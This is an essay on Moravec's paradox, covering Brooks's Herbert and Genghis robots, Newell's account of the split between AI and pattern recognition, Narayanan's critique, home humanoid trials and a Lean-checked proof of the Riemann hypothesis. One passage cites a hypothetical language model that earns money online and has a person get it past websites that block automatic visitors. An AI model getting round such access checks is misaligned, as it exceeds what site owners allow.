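Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their essays' titles suggest, since Sutton accepted that modern vision networks use convolution. Brooks's point about labels is weaker now. Many image models learn from captions that people wrote for their own purposes, and language models learn from text written for human readers, so nobody has to label each example. But the text and captions still record what people already knew. Brooks's least accurate point was his warning that ever larger training runs were unsustainable, because most of the progress since 2019 has come from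 them.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks had offered his own explanation almost thirty years earlier, when he was building mobile robots at MIT. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he attacked the idea that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. In a program built on that idea, one part turns what it sees into symbols for things such as a box, some bananas and their positions. A central part reasons about the symbols, and another part carries out the decision. Most AI researchers worked on the central part and assumed that colleagues in vision would one day supply the descriptions.

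Brooks doubted that a single description could serve every purpose. A robot reaching for bananas needs to know where they are, while one deciding whether they are rotten needs different information. He proposed connecting a system to the world through sensors and motors from the beginning, and letting it look again whenever it needed a fact. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail.

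Like Moravec, Rodney Brooks thought evolution showed that moving and sensing were the difficult part of intelligence. His paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" argues that elephants deserve study as intelligent animals even though they cannot play the game. On this account, chess programs had skipped the difficult part because people gave them the position in symbols.

He meant his robots as evidence. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. One program used a laser to find a can and drove the wheels until the arm was lined up with it. The arm's programs monitored the wheels and started to reach when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. The programs did not send one another messages about cans. If a person put a can in the hand, the robot gripped it and drew back its arm, as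 if it had found the can itself.

Genghis, a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long and weighing about a kilogram, could also cope with rough ground. Earlier robots in the series had needed smooth, flat floors, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Drop That Swatter*. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes its control system, which consisted of 57 very simple programs. Each one stored a few numbers, had a timer and exchanged short messages with others. Brooks added them in eight stages without changing the earlier ones, and the robot worked after every stage:

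1. **Standing.** Two programs for each leg hold its motors in position. One motor swings the leg forwards and backwards, and the other raises and lowers it.
2. **Walking.** Further programs lift the legs in sequence, swing them forward and put them down.
3. **Balancing.** If the ground pushes back too hard on a leg, the leg gives way a little.
4. **Lifting higher.** If a leg meets resistance as it swings forward, it rises higher on the next step.
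5. **Whiskers.** Two whiskers detect obstacles ahead, and the front legs rise higher in time.
6. **Steadying.** When the body tips steeply forwards or backwards, the heavily loaded legs stop giving way, since that would tip it further.
7. **Prowling.** The robot walks only when its infrared sensors detect something moving nearby.
8. **Steering.** The legs on the side nearer the movement take shorter backward strokes, so the robot turns towards it.

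Walking needed no overall plan for each step. One program added up the positions of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and nudged the legs until the total was zero. If one leg swings forward by 25 units, the other five each move back by 5, which pushes the body forward because their feet are on the ground. Another program set when each leg lifted, either three legs together every 1.2 seconds or one leg every 0.4 seconds.

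A later program could take control from an earlier one by replacing its messages. The earlier program regained control after 0.08 seconds unless the later one kept sending messages. Of the 57 programs, 48 were copies of the same eight, one set for each leg. Four dealt with the whiskers and tipping, and only five concerned the robot as a whole.

Brooks tested the stages on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high. The spread of readings from the sensor for forward and backward tilt was 3.6 when the robot simply walked, and it fell to 2.3 with balancing and 1.9 with steadying. The added programs improved the walk, although the test covered only one obstacle.

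Genghis could follow a slow-walking person, but it detected only a moving source of heat and could not tell who or what it was following. It did not learn, because Brooks had designed every stage by hand. His method avoided symbols but still had the problem that stopped hand-written vision programs, because somebody had to think of each reaction.

In 1990 Brooks acknowledged that he did not know how to make more than about a dozen such behaviours cooperate, how to combine information from several senses, or how to produce new behaviours automatically. He said traditional AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings, while he had shown simple tasks in messy ones. Each side could only hope that its methods would extend, traditional AI's to messier settings and his to more sophisticated tasks. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he later admitted that nothing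 anyone had built came close to what many people dreamed of.

The main evidence against Brooks is that programs without bodies learned to name objects, transcribe speech and work out what a pronoun refers to. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that intelligence doesn't need a body. (Shrikanth Narayanan is not the Arvind Narayanan who criticised Moravec's paradox.) They accept that symbols need grounding, meaning a consistent connection to something outside the symbols, but deny that the connection has to be physical.

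They define intelligence as the ability to have goals, predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They argue that a program could do all four in any environment that has stable rules and responds to its actions. Their example is a language model that has to earn a set amount of money on the internet in a fixed time. It could sell small pieces of software, compare what each method earned and concentrate on the best. A person would help only by following its instructions, for instance when a website blocks automatic visitors.

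Ma and Narayanan concede that a sense of how physical things behave may require a body, but say that intelligence does not require this sense. Their conclusion therefore depends on how they define intelligence, and a robot that has to cross a crowded room may still need that sense. Text and photographs also come from people with bodies, so the models learned from a record of physical experience without having any. Still, Brooks's explanation fails for recognising objects and transcribing speech, because programs learned to do both without moving anything.

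The body matters more obviously for housework, but recent robots suggest that it is no longer the main obstacle. The company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in Russian, reports that a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that can sense touch and control their grip, and says that NEO still needs reliable autonomous control before it can do everyday chores. If an operator can do the housework through those hands, the robot mostly lacks the program to do it alone.

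Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them. They had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, which is still far from dependable. A version trained without the company's collection of data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. Most of the robots' success therefore depended on the human examples rather than on having a body, which supports the learning explanation more than Brooks's.

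### Which problems researchers chose

Allen Newell, who had worked with Herbert Simon on some of the first AI programs, suspected that the contrast between reasoning and recognition came partly from a split in the field between two groups of researchers from 1955 to 1965 (Newell, 1983, *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*).

| | Artificial intelligence | Pattern recognition |
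|---|---|---|
| How they described an intelligent system | programs that manipulate symbols | continuous quantities, as in physics and engineering |
| Typical tasks | games, theorems, puzzles | printed characters, speech, pictures |
| Where they looked for ideas | psychology | the physiology of nerves |
| What they tried to build | systems that performed a task | systems that learned |
| University department | computer science | electrical engineering |

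Recognition programs seemed intellectually shallow to the AI researchers compared with programs that proved theorems. Newell wrote that because of this "a myth grew up" that the higher human reasoning powers were fairly easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were very hard. The myth also held that recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was merely an addition. Newell wrote this five years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, so he was describing a belief that Moravec inherited.

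By 1971 the two groups were so far apart that the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought that by almost any account they should have been one field. He warned readers that he was a participant in this history and a partisan.

Newell shows that people who compared reasoning with recognition were also comparing two communities with different methods. He offers no evidence that recognition was easy. Engineers worked on it throughout those decades, often with programs that learned, and the best systems of the 1990s still failed on ordinary photographs and telephone calls. Minsky and Papert, who belonged to the AI side, found out how hard recognition was by trying to build a robot that could stack blocks.

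Arvind Narayanan goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, saying that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all kinds of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and see whether the two are related. People who cite the paradox usually consider only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and leave out tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

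| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | measuring the brightness of a picture, playing noughts and crosses | playing football |
| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and few people write about them. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious research, because hardly anyone makes progress on them. Researchers concentrate on the other two combinations, where success is either useful or a good test of progress. Anybody who looks only at those will find that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, even if this isn't true of tasks in general. The same objection applies to comparing chess with recognising faces, since nobody picked those two tasks at random.

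Selection of this kind can produce the pattern, but it doesn't explain why researchers were so surprised. In 1966 Papert's group planned to have a program naming common objects by the end of the summer, which shows that they had badly misjudged the difficulty. Selection also doesn't explain why a particular program failed to recognise a face in a photograph taken a year later. Narayanan's argument does refute the strong form of the paradox, that difficulty for people reliably predicts ease for machines, but not the weaker claim that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines.

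Narayanan also says that the paradox cannot predict which problems AI will solve next. Erdil's 2024 forecast is some evidence against this, since it used a refined version of Moravec's argument and correctly put mathematics and programming ahead of plumbing and surgery. But people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, and stopped after deep learning suddenly improved it around 2012. Narayanan warns that a breakthrough in robotics may similarly surprise anyone who relies on the paradox.

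He thinks it matters more whether a task is closed or open. This distinction explains why machines learned chess early, but by itself it explains little about when they learned other tasks. Naming the objects in ordinary photographs is an open task, and machines learned to do it before they could make a bed.

### Automatic checking and the Riemann hypothesis

Narayanan also blames the lack of quick, reliable checks in fields such as law, which is a more specific explanation than openness.

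Mathematics has since provided a test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of proved results, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

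A much smaller proof shows what such a check involves. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and concludes that the sum is twice a whole number. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from a rule or from a result already proved. Checking a proof of millions of lines works the same way and requires no insight into why the proof works.

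A proof in Lean is therefore as closed a task as chess. The statement is exact, the rules determine which steps are allowed, and a program can check whether the proof is complete. The number of possible proofs is unlimited, but a wrong one cannot pass the check. One of the most impressive feats of machine reasoning thus came in a field where a computer can check the answer, which supports Narayanan's view that checking matters.

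He wrote in January 2026 that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. The proof counts against this claim too, at least in mathematics, because a machine helped to settle a question that had defeated people for more than 160 years. He could fairly answer that formal proof is closed and that he was thinking of fields such as law. But not all of the work was closed, because no checker can tell in advance which approach is promising. Alpöge guided the choice of approach until, in words quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People also have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

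The result also fits Moravec's account, since mathematics is a recent skill that most people find hard, and machines mastered it before housework. It is therefore not evidence for Narayanan's account over Moravec's, or the reverse. The two accounts differ on reasoning that no program can check, which Moravec would expect to be fairly easy for machines and Narayanan expects to be hard.

Automatic checking alone was also not enough. In 1956 a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw found proofs in logic, some of them new, and McDermott mentions a computer at Argonne National Laboratory that proved a new theorem in 1996. Computers could check proofs for decades before one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By then, programs had become far better at choosing which steps to try, largely by learning from examples.

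An automatic check is not always necessary either. No program could check the names of objects in photographs, but people could label the photographs quickly and mostly agreed, and networks learned from their labels. Lawyers often disagree about an argument, and a court may take years to decide, so labels for legal reasoning are slow, expensive and disputed. Housework is somewhere between the two. Anyone can see whether a robot has made the bed, but each attempt takes time in a real room, and a failed one may break something.
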